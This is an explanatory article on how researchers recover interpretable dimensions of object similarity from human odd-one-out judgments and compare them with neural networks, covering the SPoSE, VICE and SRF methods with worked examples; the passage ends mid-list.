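# Interpretable dimensions of object similarity in humans and neural networks

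## What a similarity space is and why its dimensions are hard to name

Interpretable dimensions of object similarity are properties, such as being an animal, metallic or red, that account for which objects people find alike. Psychologists recover them from millions of simple choices about photographs, without asking anyone to name a property. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to artificial neural networks, computer models that learn from examples to recognise images. They hoped to learn which networks would make good models of human cognition and where a network departs from human judgment, which matters for building more reliable systems.

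All of this work starts from a similarity space, an arrangement of objects in which every pair has a number for how alike the two are. For a dog, a cow and a car, the numbers might be 4 for dog and cow, 1 for cow and car, and 0 for dog and car. These numbers rank the pairs but leave out the reason for the ranking. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) use the same three objects to make this point in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*. A dog may resemble a cow more than a car because the dog and cow are both alive or both natural, because of their size or shape, or because of some property no one has thought of.

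### Earlier ways of finding the properties

One way to find the properties is to ask people to list them. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) reviews the main attempts. In 2005, McRae and colleagues collected 2,526 properties of 541 objects from hundreds of people. People might write that a hammer is a tool, is heavy and drives nails. In 2014, Devereux and colleagues extended this to 638 objects and 5,929 properties.

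These lists record a property as either present or absent, with no degrees. Some entries are extremely specific, while much of what most objects share is left out. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who writes that an animal "is found in Florida" but forgets to write that it is an animal. The lists also lack a context of use, so few people who describe a tomato will think to mention that it can be thrown.

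In 2016, Binder and colleagues instead chose 65 properties with evidence that the brain represents them, and asked people to rate how strongly each one applied. These ratings are graded, but they cover only the properties the experts chose in advance, and some properties are hard to rate.

Murphy and colleagues (2012) used text instead of data from people. They computed a list of numbers for each word from the words it occurs with in very large collections of writing. Most of the numbers are zero and none are negative. A word has only one list even if it has several meanings, so the animal bat and the sports bat share a list. When Zheng and colleagues used these lists to predict which two of three objects people would pair, the best version was right 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. That test covered only 129 sets of three objects, because the vocabulary lacked many of the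 words.

### The odd-one-out task

Zheng and colleagues used only behavioural data. In their odd-one-out task, or triplet task, a person sees unlabelled photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two, which is the same as picking the most similar pair. In *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the research, Riesenhuber (2020) notes that this design spares people from having to describe a dimension in words, which would be awkward when the dimension does not apply to all three objects.

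The third object acts as context. People pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because the tomato and milk are both food. If the third object is wine, they may well pair the milk with the wine instead. When the other two objects are a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown. Researchers measure the overall similarity of two objects as the share of trials containing both in which people kept them together. Using many different third objects averages out the influence of any single context.

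Other tasks could also yield a number for each pair of objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that rating scales are a problem because people use them differently, and one person may give a 7 where another would give a 5. In a task with a fixed reference object ("which of these is most like the hammer?"), people may pick the reference's most prominent feature and compare everything on that feature alone. With three objects and no reference, a single feature is less likely to settle all three comparisons, so the task may draw on more properties at once. Muttenthaler and colleagues present this last point as speculation and report no experiment that tests it.

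Many triplets have no correct answer. *From fluffy to valuable* (2020), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, gives the example of a koala, a doormat and a pretzel. The koala is the only living creature, the pretzel is the only one that people eat, and the doormat is the only one made of inorganic material. Each choice is defensible and reflects a different property.

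### The THINGS objects and the human choices

The results depend on which objects people see. In *THINGS*, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) assembled the set of objects that most of this research uses. They started from about 40,000 English words and two-word expressions rated for concreteness, and kept 8,671 concrete nouns. Screening by hand left 3,397. They then merged synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" and split words with several meanings, which left 3,228 concepts. Finally, they showed online workers a photograph of each concept and asked them to name it. They kept 1,854 concepts and dropped 1,374, mostly because people used a broader name ("bird" for a blue jay) or could not agree on one.

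The remaining 1,854 object concepts have 26,107 photographs, with at least 12 for each concept. The human choices use one photograph per concept. The hand screening removed places, people in particular roles (such as doctors and pilots), and objects identifiable only by reading text on them. A dimension for places or occupations is therefore unlikely to emerge from this set, even if it matters in human thought.

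The human data come in two main sizes. The 2019 analysis used 1,450,119 choices, after Zheng and colleagues had removed about 9% for signs of careless responding. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) used essentially the same collection, usually given as 1.46 million choices from nearly 5,500 people. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) enlarged it to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people.

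Both collections are small compared with the number of possible triplets. With 1,854 objects there are about 1.06 billion, so the first collection covers roughly 0.14% of them and the second about 0.44%. Such a small sample can still suffice if the choices depend on a few dozen properties. An embedding is a table that gives each object a numerical weight on each dimension. With 49 dimensions, the number in the first large analyses, the table has about 91,000 weights to estimate, far fewer than a billion separate outcomes. The set also contains many animals, tools and foods, so choices about one animal help predict choices about another.

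Muttenthaler and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula for the number of choices that guarantees a given accuracy on new triplets. That number grows with the number of objects times the number of dimensions, and does not depend on how many triplets are possible. The formula is conservative, and for 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions, with their suggested settings, it gives about 7.3 million choices, more than either collection contains.

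The better evidence that the sample is large enough is that a model fitted to it can predict the similarity of pairs left out of the fitting. Zheng and colleagues collected choices for every possible triplet of 48 of the objects, then fitted their model, SPoSE, without any choice that involved two of the 48 together. The similarities it predicted for those pairs correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. When Hebart and colleagues refitted the model to a larger collection of choices, its overall accuracy on new choices did not improve (64.1%, against 64.6% before). But its predictions of similarity within a category, such as between one animal and another, improved for seven of eight existing datasets.

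An accuracy of 64% is close to the noise ceiling, which is the best accuracy any model could reach given that people disagree with each other and with themselves. If 15 of 25 people pick the doormat and 10 pick the koala, a model that gives one answer per triplet can match at most 60% of them. Zheng and colleagues estimated the ceiling at 67.3%. They had 1,000 triplets judged 25 times each, kept the 614 that had at least 20 usable answers, and averaged the share of people who gave the most popular answer to each triplet.

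The later collection gave similar values of about 68% when different people judged the same triplet. When the same person judged a triplet twice, the ceiling rose to 86%. That figure is probably too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their answer. Even so, the gap suggests that part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between individuals rather than chance. An embedding fitted to everyone's combined choices describes what participants have in common and leaves those differences out.

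### Why the axes of a similarity map rarely mean anything

Several standard methods turn measured similarities into a map. One of them, multidimensional scaling, places objects so that the distances between them match their measured dissimilarities. For example, *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks* reports an experiment in which 16 people searched for an odd picture among others, drawn from a set of 32 objects. A fast search meant two pictures looked different, and scaling turned the search times into a two-dimensional map with similar-looking objects close together.

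Rotating such a map by any angle leaves all the distances unchanged, so the measurements determine the objects' relative positions but not the direction of the axes. The same is true when similarity is the dot product of two objects' embeddings, which is calculated by multiplying their weights on each dimension and adding the results. The table below shows an embedding of the dog, the cow and the car, and the same embedding rotated by 45 degrees.

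| Object | First embedding: "animal" | First embedding: "large" | Turned: axis 1 | Turned: axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Cow | 2 | 1 | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both embeddings give a similarity of 4 for dog and cow, 1 for cow and car, and 0 for dog and car, so we could not tell them apart from similarity judgments. Each column of the first embedding has an obvious name, but axis 1 of the second blends "animal" and "large". In the second, dog and car have a similarity of zero only because a positive product on one axis cancels a negative one on the other.

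Principal component analysis sets the direction of its axes by a statistical rule. The first axis follows the direction in which the objects differ most, and each later axis follows the largest remaining difference at right angles to the earlier ones. Properties of real objects tend to go together (animals are also natural, and many are furry), so the direction of greatest difference usually mixes several properties. Mahner and colleagues (2026) observe that the axes from both methods are often hard to interpret beyond the first few.

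Two constraints narrow the choice. The first is non-negativity, which requires every weight to be zero or greater. This rules out the turned embedding above and every other turn that mixes the two columns. The dog has weight only on "animal" and the car only on "large", so any such turn gives one of them a negative weight. The second is sparsity, which keeps most weights at or near zero. It matters most when objects have a little of every property, because non-negativity alone then leaves some room to turn the axes.

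Psychology and neuroscience also gave reasons to expect these constraints to help. Mahner and colleagues justify sparsity by observing that a few properties usually characterise a real object. They say non-negativity favours descriptions by parts that add up, in which an object has either some of a property or none, and no property cancels another. Riesenhuber points to neuroscientific evidence that the brain represents a stimulus with a small subset of active neurons.

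The link between the two constraints and interpretable dimensions is plausible but unproven, and Muttenthaler and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis. Because the researchers impose sparsity, a sparse embedding is not independent evidence that human representations are sparse. Non-negativity also has a drawback. Two small objects both have weights near zero on a "large" dimension, so that dimension adds almost nothing to their similarity. The embedding needs a second dimension, "small", to capture what they share.

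### Semantic dimensions, visual dimensions and the single score

Researchers classify the resulting dimensions by what the objects with the highest weights have in common. A dimension is semantic if those objects share a kind or a meaning, as with food or technology, and visual if they share only an appearance, as with round, green or stringy things. Mahner and colleagues give "green and organic" as an example of a mixed dimension. They used this distinction to show that image-recognition networks rely more on visual properties than people do.

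The line between the two is not always clear. A photograph of a strawberry shows something red and also brings to mind a fruit, and a participant may respond to either. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* tried to separate the two influences by collecting over 1.3 million odd-one-out choices about words, which carry no image features, and comparing the resulting dimensions with those from pictures.

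The most common way to compare two systems, representational similarity analysis (RSA), doesn't use dimensions. Researchers compute a table of pairwise similarities for each system and correlate the two tables, which gives a single number. Only the tables need the same format, so the systems can be as different as a person, a brain region and a neural network. In the 2023 collection, for example, Hebart and colleagues correlated people's similarity judgments with brain activity and found the closest match in ventral temporal and lateral occipital areas, which are part of the higher visual cortex.

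RSA can also test whether a particular property, such as animacy, affects similarity. A researcher can build a table in which all animals are alike and all other objects are alike, then correlate it with the measured table. But other properties shape the measured table too, so a real effect of animacy may be hard to detect if it contributes little to the total. This method also tests only properties that the researcher has already thought of.

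Without such a hypothesis, the number gives only the degree of similarity. Suppose two networks each correlate at 0.5 with human judgments. One might group animals and foods much as people do but ignore colour, while the other might match people on colour and shape but miss what the objects are for. RSA would give both networks the same score, without showing which properties each shares with people.

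## Fitting a sparse, non-negative embedding to odd-one-out choices

To show which properties two systems share, researchers need an embedding whose columns people can name. Zheng and colleagues designed SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding) to estimate one from odd-one-out choices alone. The method starts with random weights, uses them to predict each choice, and gradually adjusts them until the predictions fit the choices as closely as possible.

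### From weights to choices

The model gives every object a weight of zero or more on each dimension. Zheng and colleagues interpret this weight as the degree to which a property is present in the object and influences behaviour. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their weights. Here are three objects with invented weights on three dimensions.

| Object | Animal | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
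| Lobster | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Dog | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tomato | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The lobster and the dog share only the "animal" dimension, so their similarity is 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.80. The lobster and the tomato share "food" (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96) and "red" (0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90), so their similarity is 1.86. The dog and the tomato share no dimensions, so their similarity is 0.

People do not always keep the most similar pair together, so the model predicts a probability for each of the three pairs. It takes the exponential of a pair's similarity (the constant e, about 2.718, raised to that power) and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for all three pairs. For the lobster and the dog, this gives:

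P(lobster–dog) = exp(1.80) / [exp(1.80) + exp(1.86) + exp(0)] = 6.05 / (6.05 + 6.42 + 1.00) ≈ 0.45

| Pair kept together | Odd one out | Similarity | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster–tomato | Dog | 1.86 | 6.42 | 0.48 |
| Lobster–dog | Tomato | 1.80 | 6.05 | 0.45 |
| Dog–tomato | Lobster | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The model predicts that people will split almost evenly between leaving out the dog and the tomato, and that a few will leave out the lobster. Statisticians call this rule a multinomial logit. Researchers still use it in this form. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) restates the equation and takes the published SPoSE weights as its reference for human representations.

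The third object affects the prediction even when the weights of the other two stay the same. If we replace the tomato with a grey filing cabinet that has zero weight on all three dimensions, the probability of keeping the lobster and dog together rises from 0.45 to 0.75. Their similarity is still 1.80, but the other two pairs now have a similarity of zero.

A property that all three objects have to the same degree does not affect the choice. If three animals each have a weight of 1.5 on "animal", this adds 2.25 to the similarity of every pair, and the equal amounts cancel in the division. The choice then depends on their other differences. Zheng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of triplet. When two objects belong to one category and the third does not, the number of properties the two share mostly decides the outcome. When all three belong to the same category, they share most of their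 properties, so the exact weights matter. When all three come from different categories, the choice may depend on a single visible feature, such as two of the photographs being very red.

The model can predict near-certain choices because its weights have no upper limit. If we rescaled every object's weights to length 1, as many methods do, similarities would lie between 0 and 1. Even with two identical objects and a third that had nothing in common with them, the predicted probability of choosing the third as the odd one out would be only e / (e + 2), or 58%. People agree far more often than that on easy triplets, such as two birds and a lorry.

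The dot product depends on how strong the weights are as well as how closely they match. If three objects have weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on a single dimension, the two weaker objects have a similarity of only 0.25, despite their identical weights, while each has a similarity of 0.75 with the strong one. A model based on the distance between weights would instead pair the two weaker objects. Zheng and colleagues tried a version with straight-line distance, and it predicted choices about as well, though slightly worse overall. The choice data therefore give only mild support for the dot product over distance.

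Older methods for learning embeddings from comparisons did not suit the task. A generalised form of multidimensional scaling, published by Agarwal and colleagues in 2007, could have accepted the sparsity and non-negativity constraints, but it does not produce probabilities. A 2011 method by Tamuz and colleagues produces probabilities for a task in which people say which of two objects is more like a reference object. Extending it to three-way choices would have meant tuning another constant besides the one that controls sparsity.

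### The loss function

To fit the weights, a computer minimises a single number, the loss. It has two parts:

loss = −Σ log P(pair that the person kept together) + λ Σ (all weights), with every weight ≥ 0

The first sum runs over all the choices used for fitting and measures how badly the model predicts them. It appears without its minus sign in the 2019 paper, and minimising the loss as printed would favour the worst predictions. Muttenthaler and colleagues include the sign in their paper on VICE, a later Bayesian version of the method.

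In the example above, the loss increases by −log 0.45, or about 0.80, if the person leaves out the tomato. It increases by 2.60 if the person leaves out the lobster, because the model gave that choice a low probability. Guessing would add 1.10 every time, so the model does better than guessing on a trial only when it gives the person's choice a probability above one in three.

Each choice also determines which weights to raise and which to lower. If the person left out the tomato, the loss falls when the lobster and the dog become more similar and the other two pairs become less similar. The largest change is an increase in the lobster's weight on "animal", while its weights on "food" and "red" go down. The tomato's weight on "animal" would also fall, but it is already zero and the constraint keeps it from going negative.

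The same choice also pushes up the dog's weights on "food" and "red", since raising either weight makes the dog more similar to the lobster. We can't tell from one choice which property the person had in mind, but other choices correct the mistake. When a dog appears with a pizza and a car, people seldom pair the dog with the pizza, so those trials push the dog's weight on "food" back towards zero. The weights that remain are the ones that help predict choices across the more than 2,000 triplets in which each object appears.

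The second part of the loss is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, which is just their sum here because no weight is negative. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. L1 suits a sparse embedding because it pushes every weight toward zero with the same force, whatever the weight's size, so a weight stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. The common alternative, an L2 penalty, sums the squares of the weights. It pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights above zero.

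### Starting with 90 dimensions and keeping 49

Zheng and colleagues fitted the weights to about 1.3 million choices and held back the remaining tenth, about 145,000, to choose λ. They tried 16 values between 0.0070 and 0.0100 and kept 0.008, which gave the lowest prediction loss on the held-back choices. The right value depends on how the software scales the first part of the loss, so 0.008 means little by itself.

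This procedure selects the λ that gives the best predictions, without measuring whether people can name the resulting dimensions. It would therefore not select a slightly larger penalty that gave clearer dimensions but slightly worse predictions.

The fitting used Adam, a standard algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss. It went through the choices 1,000 times, with an initial step size of 0.001. The loss has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, so Adam is not guaranteed to find the best one. Different random starting points lead to similar but not identical embeddings.

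The researchers also had to choose how many dimensions to start with, and they chose 90, more than they expected to need. By the end of the fit, many dimensions had shrunk to an average weight below 0.02 per object, while the most widely used dimension had an average of 0.64 and a maximum of 2.3. They discarded the near-empty dimensions and kept 49. The penalty does not bring the weights in the discarded dimensions exactly to zero, because Adam works from random batches of choices and each batch shifts the weights a little.

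The embedding is also sparse for individual objects. The typical object has weight on 14 of the 49 dimensions, and the number ranges from 3 to 29 across objects.

Later studies have kept the procedure and changed its settings. In 2023, Hebart and colleagues refitted the model to the larger collection, using random starting weights between 0 and 1, batches of 100 choices and a λ of 0.00385. In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau (2025) applied SPoSE to 768 one-second videos of people doing things such as cycling or slicing. They started with 100 dimensions and ended with 28.

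The rule for discarding dimensions has changed as well. In 2023, Hebart and colleagues removed a dimension only if every object had a weight below 0.1 on it. This rule would keep a dimension with a weight of 2 on one object and zero on the other 1,853, which the 2019 rule would discard because its average weight is about 0.001. The two rules can therefore give different numbers of dimensions for the same fit, and neither threshold has a theoretical justification. VICE replaces the cut-off with a statistical criterion. SRF (Similarity-Based Representation Factorization), which Mahner and colleagues introduced in 2026, first turns the choices into a table of pairwise similarities, then extracts the dimensions from that table.

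### Why the L1 penalty merges similar dimensions

The L1 penalty pulls individual weights towards zero, and it can also empty whole dimensions, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. Suppose two of the 90 dimensions both come to pick out animals, and a dog and a cow each have a weight of 1 on both. The two dimensions add 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 to the similarity of the dog and the cow. A single dimension on which each animal has a weight of √2, about 1.41, also adds 2. The predictions are the same, but each animal now adds 1.41 to the L1 penalty instead of 2, a reduction of 29%. The fit therefore moves towards one animal dimension and leaves the other empty.

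Merging the two dimensions would not reduce an L2 penalty, because the squares of the two original weights add up to 2, and the square of the merged weight, 1.41, is also 2. Duplicate dimensions could then persist indefinitely, and the number of dimensions left at the end would provide little information about the data.

Dimensions that are merely similar can also merge, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate. Suppose "plant" and "green" are separate dimensions. A leaf has weights of 1.2 and 1.0 on them, while a green car and a green bottle each have 0 and 1.0. The merged dimension gives each object the sum of its two weights divided by √2, which is 1.56 for the leaf and 0.71 for the car and the bottle. The similarity of the car and the leaf hardly changes, from 1.0 to 1.1. But the similarity of the car and the bottle falls from 1.0 to 0.5, so the model will underestimate how often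 people pair them. Whether the two dimensions stay separate depends on how many choices involve pairs like the car and the bottle.

The human data contain such a case. Hebart and colleagues report that some of the 66 dimensions in the 2023 embedding came from splitting dimensions that the earlier embedding had mixed, such as plant-related and green. More data should have this effect, because each additional choice about green cars and bottles adds to the prediction loss from keeping the two merged. But the refit also used a different λ, so the extra data may not be the only cause.

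A single dimension in a SPoSE embedding may therefore combine several properties that usually occur together. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this possible disadvantage but argue that it is small. If two dimensions are very similar, the choices may not contain enough information for any method to separate them, and a few merged dimensions may be easier to interpret than many that look redundant. This argument is convincing for near-duplicates but weaker for properties like plants and greenness, which did separate in a larger collection.

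### How well the model predicts choices

Zheng and colleagues tested the 49 dimensions on the 614 triplets that they had used to estimate the noise ceiling but not to fit the model. For each triplet, the model predicted the pair with the highest probability. Its predictions matched 63.7% of people's choices, compared with a ceiling of 67.3% and 33.3% for guessing. The model's accuracy was therefore about 89% of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

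The true ceiling may be slightly lower than the estimate, which would put the model even closer to it. The estimate uses the share of people who gave the most popular answer, and with about 25 answers per triplet, chance inflates that share. If people had no preference among three objects, the true ceiling for that triplet would be 33%, but the most popular answer would still get about 43% of 25 votes on average. The inflation is much smaller for triplets with a clear favourite.

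For comparison, Zheng and colleagues made the same predictions from two kinds of word vector, which are lists of numbers derived from text. The first kind, from Murphy and colleagues, is sparse and non-negative. For the second, Pilehvar and Collier (2016) combined ordinary word vectors with WordNet, a database of word meanings, to give each sense of a word its own vector. These sense vectors contain negative numbers and few zeros. The researchers tested each kind in a 50-number version, to match SPoSE, and in the longer version that its creators had found to work best.

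| Test | SPoSE (49) | Sense vectors (50) | Sense vectors (300) | Murphy vectors (50) | Murphy vectors (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on randomly chosen triplets | 0.637 | 0.486 | 0.493 | 0.397 | 0.491 |
| Accuracy on all triplets of 48 objects | 0.592 | 0.400 | 0.425 | 0.331 | 0.412 |
| Correlation with measured similarities of the 48 objects | 0.899 | 0.295 | 0.389 | 0.005 | 0.256 |

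SPoSE did best in every row, but the comparison was uneven. SPoSE was trained on more than a million choices from the same task, about the same photographs, while the word vectors came from text and were not adjusted to the task. The results show that distances between word vectors are a poor substitute for people's similarity judgments, but not that text lacks the relevant information. Zheng and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the 300-number sense vectors predicted the properties people list for objects as well as one trained on SPoSE did.

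The second and third rows come from the harder test, in which the model was fitted without any comparisons among the 48 objects. It had to predict how a beaver compares with a pizza, for instance, from how each compared with objects outside the 48. Each of the 48 also came from a different category, so no triplet contained an easy pair such as two animals. Accuracy fell to 59.2%. Each of these triplets had only two or three responses, too few for a reliable ceiling, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the model and how much from greater disagreement among people.

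The correlation of 0.90 looks much more impressive than the accuracy of 59%, though both come from the same 43,200 choices. Accuracy depends on single choices, which are noisy. The measured similarity of a pair is an average over the roughly 115 trials in which the pair appeared, which removes most of the noise. The two figures are consistent if the weights capture the general pattern of similarity well and individual choices vary a good deal around it. The correlation is the more relevant result for using the dimensions to describe how objects relate to each other.

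### What the model assumes

SPoSE combines everyone's choices and fits a single table of weights. Zheng and colleagues state that they do not separate two sources of randomness, one person's inconsistency from trial to trial and the differences between people. The prediction of 0.48 and 0.45 for the lobster triplet could mean that everyone is undecided, or that half the population always groups by animal and the other half by food and colour. Both populations would produce the same choices overall and therefore the same embedding, so a dimension may be important to some people and irrelevant to others.

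The model also assumes that similarity is symmetric, because a dot product is the same in either order. The task could not reveal an asymmetry anyway, since choosing the odd one out pairs the other two objects without indicating which was compared to which. For example, if people find a toy horse more like a horse than a horse is like a toy horse, neither their choices nor the embedding will show the difference.

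A more serious restriction is that an object's weights are the same in every triplet. The third object can still change the prediction, as in the filing cabinet example, because it forms pairs that compete with the pair made by the other two. But the model cannot represent a third object making people pay more attention to colour, or reminding them that a tomato can be thrown. If the third object does have such effects, the model averages over them and treats the remaining variation as randomness.

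This can matter only a little for accuracy on randomly chosen triplets, because the model is just 3.6 percentage points below the ceiling and a more flexible model of the same pooled choices could gain little. But most random triplets mix objects from different categories. Shifts of attention might matter more among three birds or three chairs, which rarely come up together. Zheng and colleagues proposed collecting more triplets within categories for this reason, and also asking people to judge by one named attribute at a time, such as size or colour.

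A property that all the objects share equally cannot appear in the embedding, however many choices people make. All the THINGS objects are physical, for example. A dimension on which every object had the same weight would add the same amount to the similarity of all three pairs in every triplet, so it would never change a prediction, and the L1 penalty would remove it. Other properties are missing because they affect too few choices for the improvement in fit to outweigh the penalty. As Zheng and colleagues point out, people know much more about each object than the task requires. The 49 dimensions cover only the knowledge that distinguishes these objects often enough to measure.

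## Choosing the method and the number of dimensions

A property that affects few choices may get its own dimension under one method and none under another. In SPoSE, this depends on the penalty λ and the cut-off for discarding near-empty dimensions. The two main alternatives are VICE and SRF. VICE uses the same odd-one-out choices as SPoSE but also estimates how certain each weight is, and keeps only dimensions with enough certain weights. SRF starts from a table of pairwise similarities, so it also works with data other than choices, such as ratings or brain recordings.

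### VICE: a prior with a spike and a slab

SPoSE's L1 penalty is equivalent to a prior, an assumption about the weights that is set before seeing any data. This prior is exponential, meaning that small weights are common and larger ones become steadily rarer. Muttenthaler and colleagues plotted the weights on SPoSE's two most important dimensions and found a different distribution, with most objects in a spike at zero and the rest spread widely over larger weights. The data can override a poor prior when there are over a million choices, but the prior has more influence on the result when there are fewer.

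VICE therefore uses a spike-and-slab prior, a mixture of two bell curves centred on zero:

prior for a weight = π × (narrow curve) + (1 − π) × (wide curve)

For the THINGS choices, the best settings were π = 0.6, with standard deviations of 0.125 for the narrow curve and 0.5 for the wide one. With these settings, the prior pulls a weight of 0.2 towards zero about four times as strongly as a weight of 0.5, while an L1 penalty would pull both equally. The prior can therefore remove small weights without shrinking moderate ones much. The pull increases again for very large weights, and the largest weight in any of the THINGS fits was about 2.6.

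VICE also estimates a mean and a variance for every weight, where SPoSE estimates a single number. At each step of the fit, the computer draws a value for each weight from a bell curve with that mean and variance. It sets negative values to zero, then predicts the choices with the same formula as SPoSE. It adjusts the means and variances to reduce this loss, where n is the number of choices:

loss = −(average log probability of people's choices) + (1/n) × [log density of the drawn weights under their own curves − log density under the prior]

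The second part keeps the curves close to the prior. It is divided by n, so it matters less as the data grow. The more a weight affects the predictions, the narrower its curve becomes. Researchers who need a single embedding use the means of the curves.

VICE uses the variances to decide which dimensions to prune. For each dimension, it counts the objects whose weight has at least a 95% probability of being above zero, with a statistical correction for testing so many objects. It discards any dimension with five or fewer such objects. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.2, an object with a mean weight of 0.4 counts because the probability is about 98%, but an object with a mean weight of 0.2 does not because the probability is 84%. The threshold of five objects is still arbitrary, since it comes from a convention in research on property lists.

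The fit stops once the number of surviving dimensions has stayed the same for 500 passes through the data, whereas SPoSE stops after a fixed number of passes. A stable count does not guarantee that the individual weights have stopped changing, but it prevents researchers from reporting a number of dimensions that is still falling.

### How VICE compares with SPoSE

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted both methods to three sets of choices, one each about the THINGS objects, adjectives and foods. They ran each fit from 20 random starting points, beginning with 100 dimensions and making 2,000 passes each time. The accuracies below come from a representative fit, and the dimension counts are averages over all 20.

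| Items | VICE accuracy | SPoSE accuracy | VICE dimensions | SPoSE dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 63.8% | 63.7% | 44 | 52 |
| 2,372 adjectives | 55.9% | 56.2% | 21 | 22 |
| 36 foods | 69.3% | 69.8% | 5 | 16 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The two methods also matched the proportions of people who gave each answer about equally closely. The difference in the number of dimensions is significant for objects and foods. For foods, SPoSE used three times as many dimensions as VICE to predict choices equally well.

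The advantage of VICE appears with less data. The researchers refitted both methods to 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the THINGS choices. With 5%, or roughly 65,000 choices, SPoSE predicted only slightly better than guessing. With 10%, its results varied widely with the starting point and the part of the data used. In both cases, VICE did much better than guessing and its results varied little. This makes VICE the safer choice for a laboratory experiment with tens or hundreds of participants, and for any study that requires an estimate of how certain a weight is.

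VICE has three settings to tune, compared with one for SPoSE. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried 180 combinations, and they estimate that the whole study used about 40 million processor hours. New users can probably avoid most of this computing, because a default combination came within 1.5 percentage points of the best accuracy on all three datasets.

### SRF: from choices to a table of similarities

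To apply SRF to odd-one-out choices, Mahner and colleagues first turn them into one number per pair:

s = (c + 1) / (m + 2)

Here m is the number of trials that showed both objects, and c is the number of those trials in which people kept them together. The added 1 and 2 prevent a pair with very few trials from getting an extreme value, as in these invented counts.

| Pair | Trials (m) | Kept together (c) | c/m | s |
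|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–cow | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Dog–tomato | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Lobster–tomato | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Lobster–car | 0 | 0 | none | left blank |

The smoothing matters because the counts are small. Even in the 4.70 million choices of *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, the average pair appears only about eight times. The smoothing also introduces a slight bias because it pulls every value towards one half, while random answers would keep a pair together a third of the time.

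This step discards information about the third object, because the table averages over all the third objects. SPoSE and VICE use that information, such as the fact that someone paired the lobster with the tomato when the third object was a dog.

SRF then looks for a table of non-negative weights, W, with a row for each object and a column for each dimension, such that

S ≈ WWᵀ

S is the table of similarities, and WWᵀ is the table of dot products between every two rows of W. The fit minimises the sum of squared differences between the measured similarities and the corresponding dot products. Blank entries don't affect the weights, but the finished embedding still predicts their values. This method is called symmetric non-negative matrix factorisation, and Mahner and other colleagues used a related version to compare 162 vision networks.

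To fit W, the computer keeps a complete working copy of the table. It adjusts W to match the copy, then updates the copy. It sets each observed entry to a value between the measured similarity and the current prediction, and each blank entry to the prediction. These steps repeat until the copy and the predictions agree.

SRF has no sparsity penalty and relies on non-negativity to produce sparsity. Nothing empties surplus dimensions during the fit, so researchers must fix the number of dimensions beforehand. The weights also differ in meaning from SPoSE weights. People fairly often keep two unrelated objects together when the third object is also unrelated, so the pair's measured similarity is above zero. SRF can reproduce this similarity only by giving both objects some weight on the same dimension, while SPoSE can do so without a shared dimension.

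### Why ordinary cross-validation picks too many dimensions

Researchers usually choose the number of dimensions by cross-validation. They hide some of the data, fit the model with different numbers of dimensions, and keep the number that predicts the hidden data best. This works only if the hidden data contain information that the visible data don't. In a table of similarities, the visible entries may already determine the hidden ones.

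Suppose a single dimension produces all the similarities, and the lobster, the dog and the cow have weights of 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying the weights gives the lobster a similarity of 1 with itself, 2 with the dog and 3 with the cow. If we hide the similarity of the dog and the cow, we can still calculate it from the visible similarities as 2 × 3 / 1 = 6. Predicting a 6 therefore shows only that the model is consistent with the visible similarities.

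The same reasoning holds for any number of dimensions r, with r objects in place of the lobster. If we know how similar those r objects are to one another and to all the other objects, we can calculate the rest of the table, as long as none of the r is redundant. For n objects, this requires nr − r(r + 1)/2 pairs. With 1,854 objects and 35 dimensions, that is 64,260 of the 1.72 million pairs, or less than 4%. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation leaves 80% of the pairs visible at a time.

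With noise-free data, the prediction error would fall to zero at the true number of dimensions and stay there for every larger number, so no single number would have the lowest error. Real similarities contain noise, so small chance variations determine where the lowest error falls. Mahner and colleagues argue that this favours larger numbers, because models with spare dimensions score well for matching values that the visible pairs already imply. The extra dimensions may then describe noise but still look meaningful to someone inspecting their top objects.

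Their solution is to thin out the table before cross-validation begins, so that the visible pairs imply less about the hidden ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. Remove pairs at random and count how many of the table's main directions of variation remain stable.
2. Find the smallest share of pairs that preserves at least 90% of the strength of those directions. For the THINGS choices, this is 65%.
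3. Keep a random set of pairs just large enough for each training set to contain that share. With five folds this is 81% of all pairs, of which each fit uses 65% and predicts the remaining 16%.
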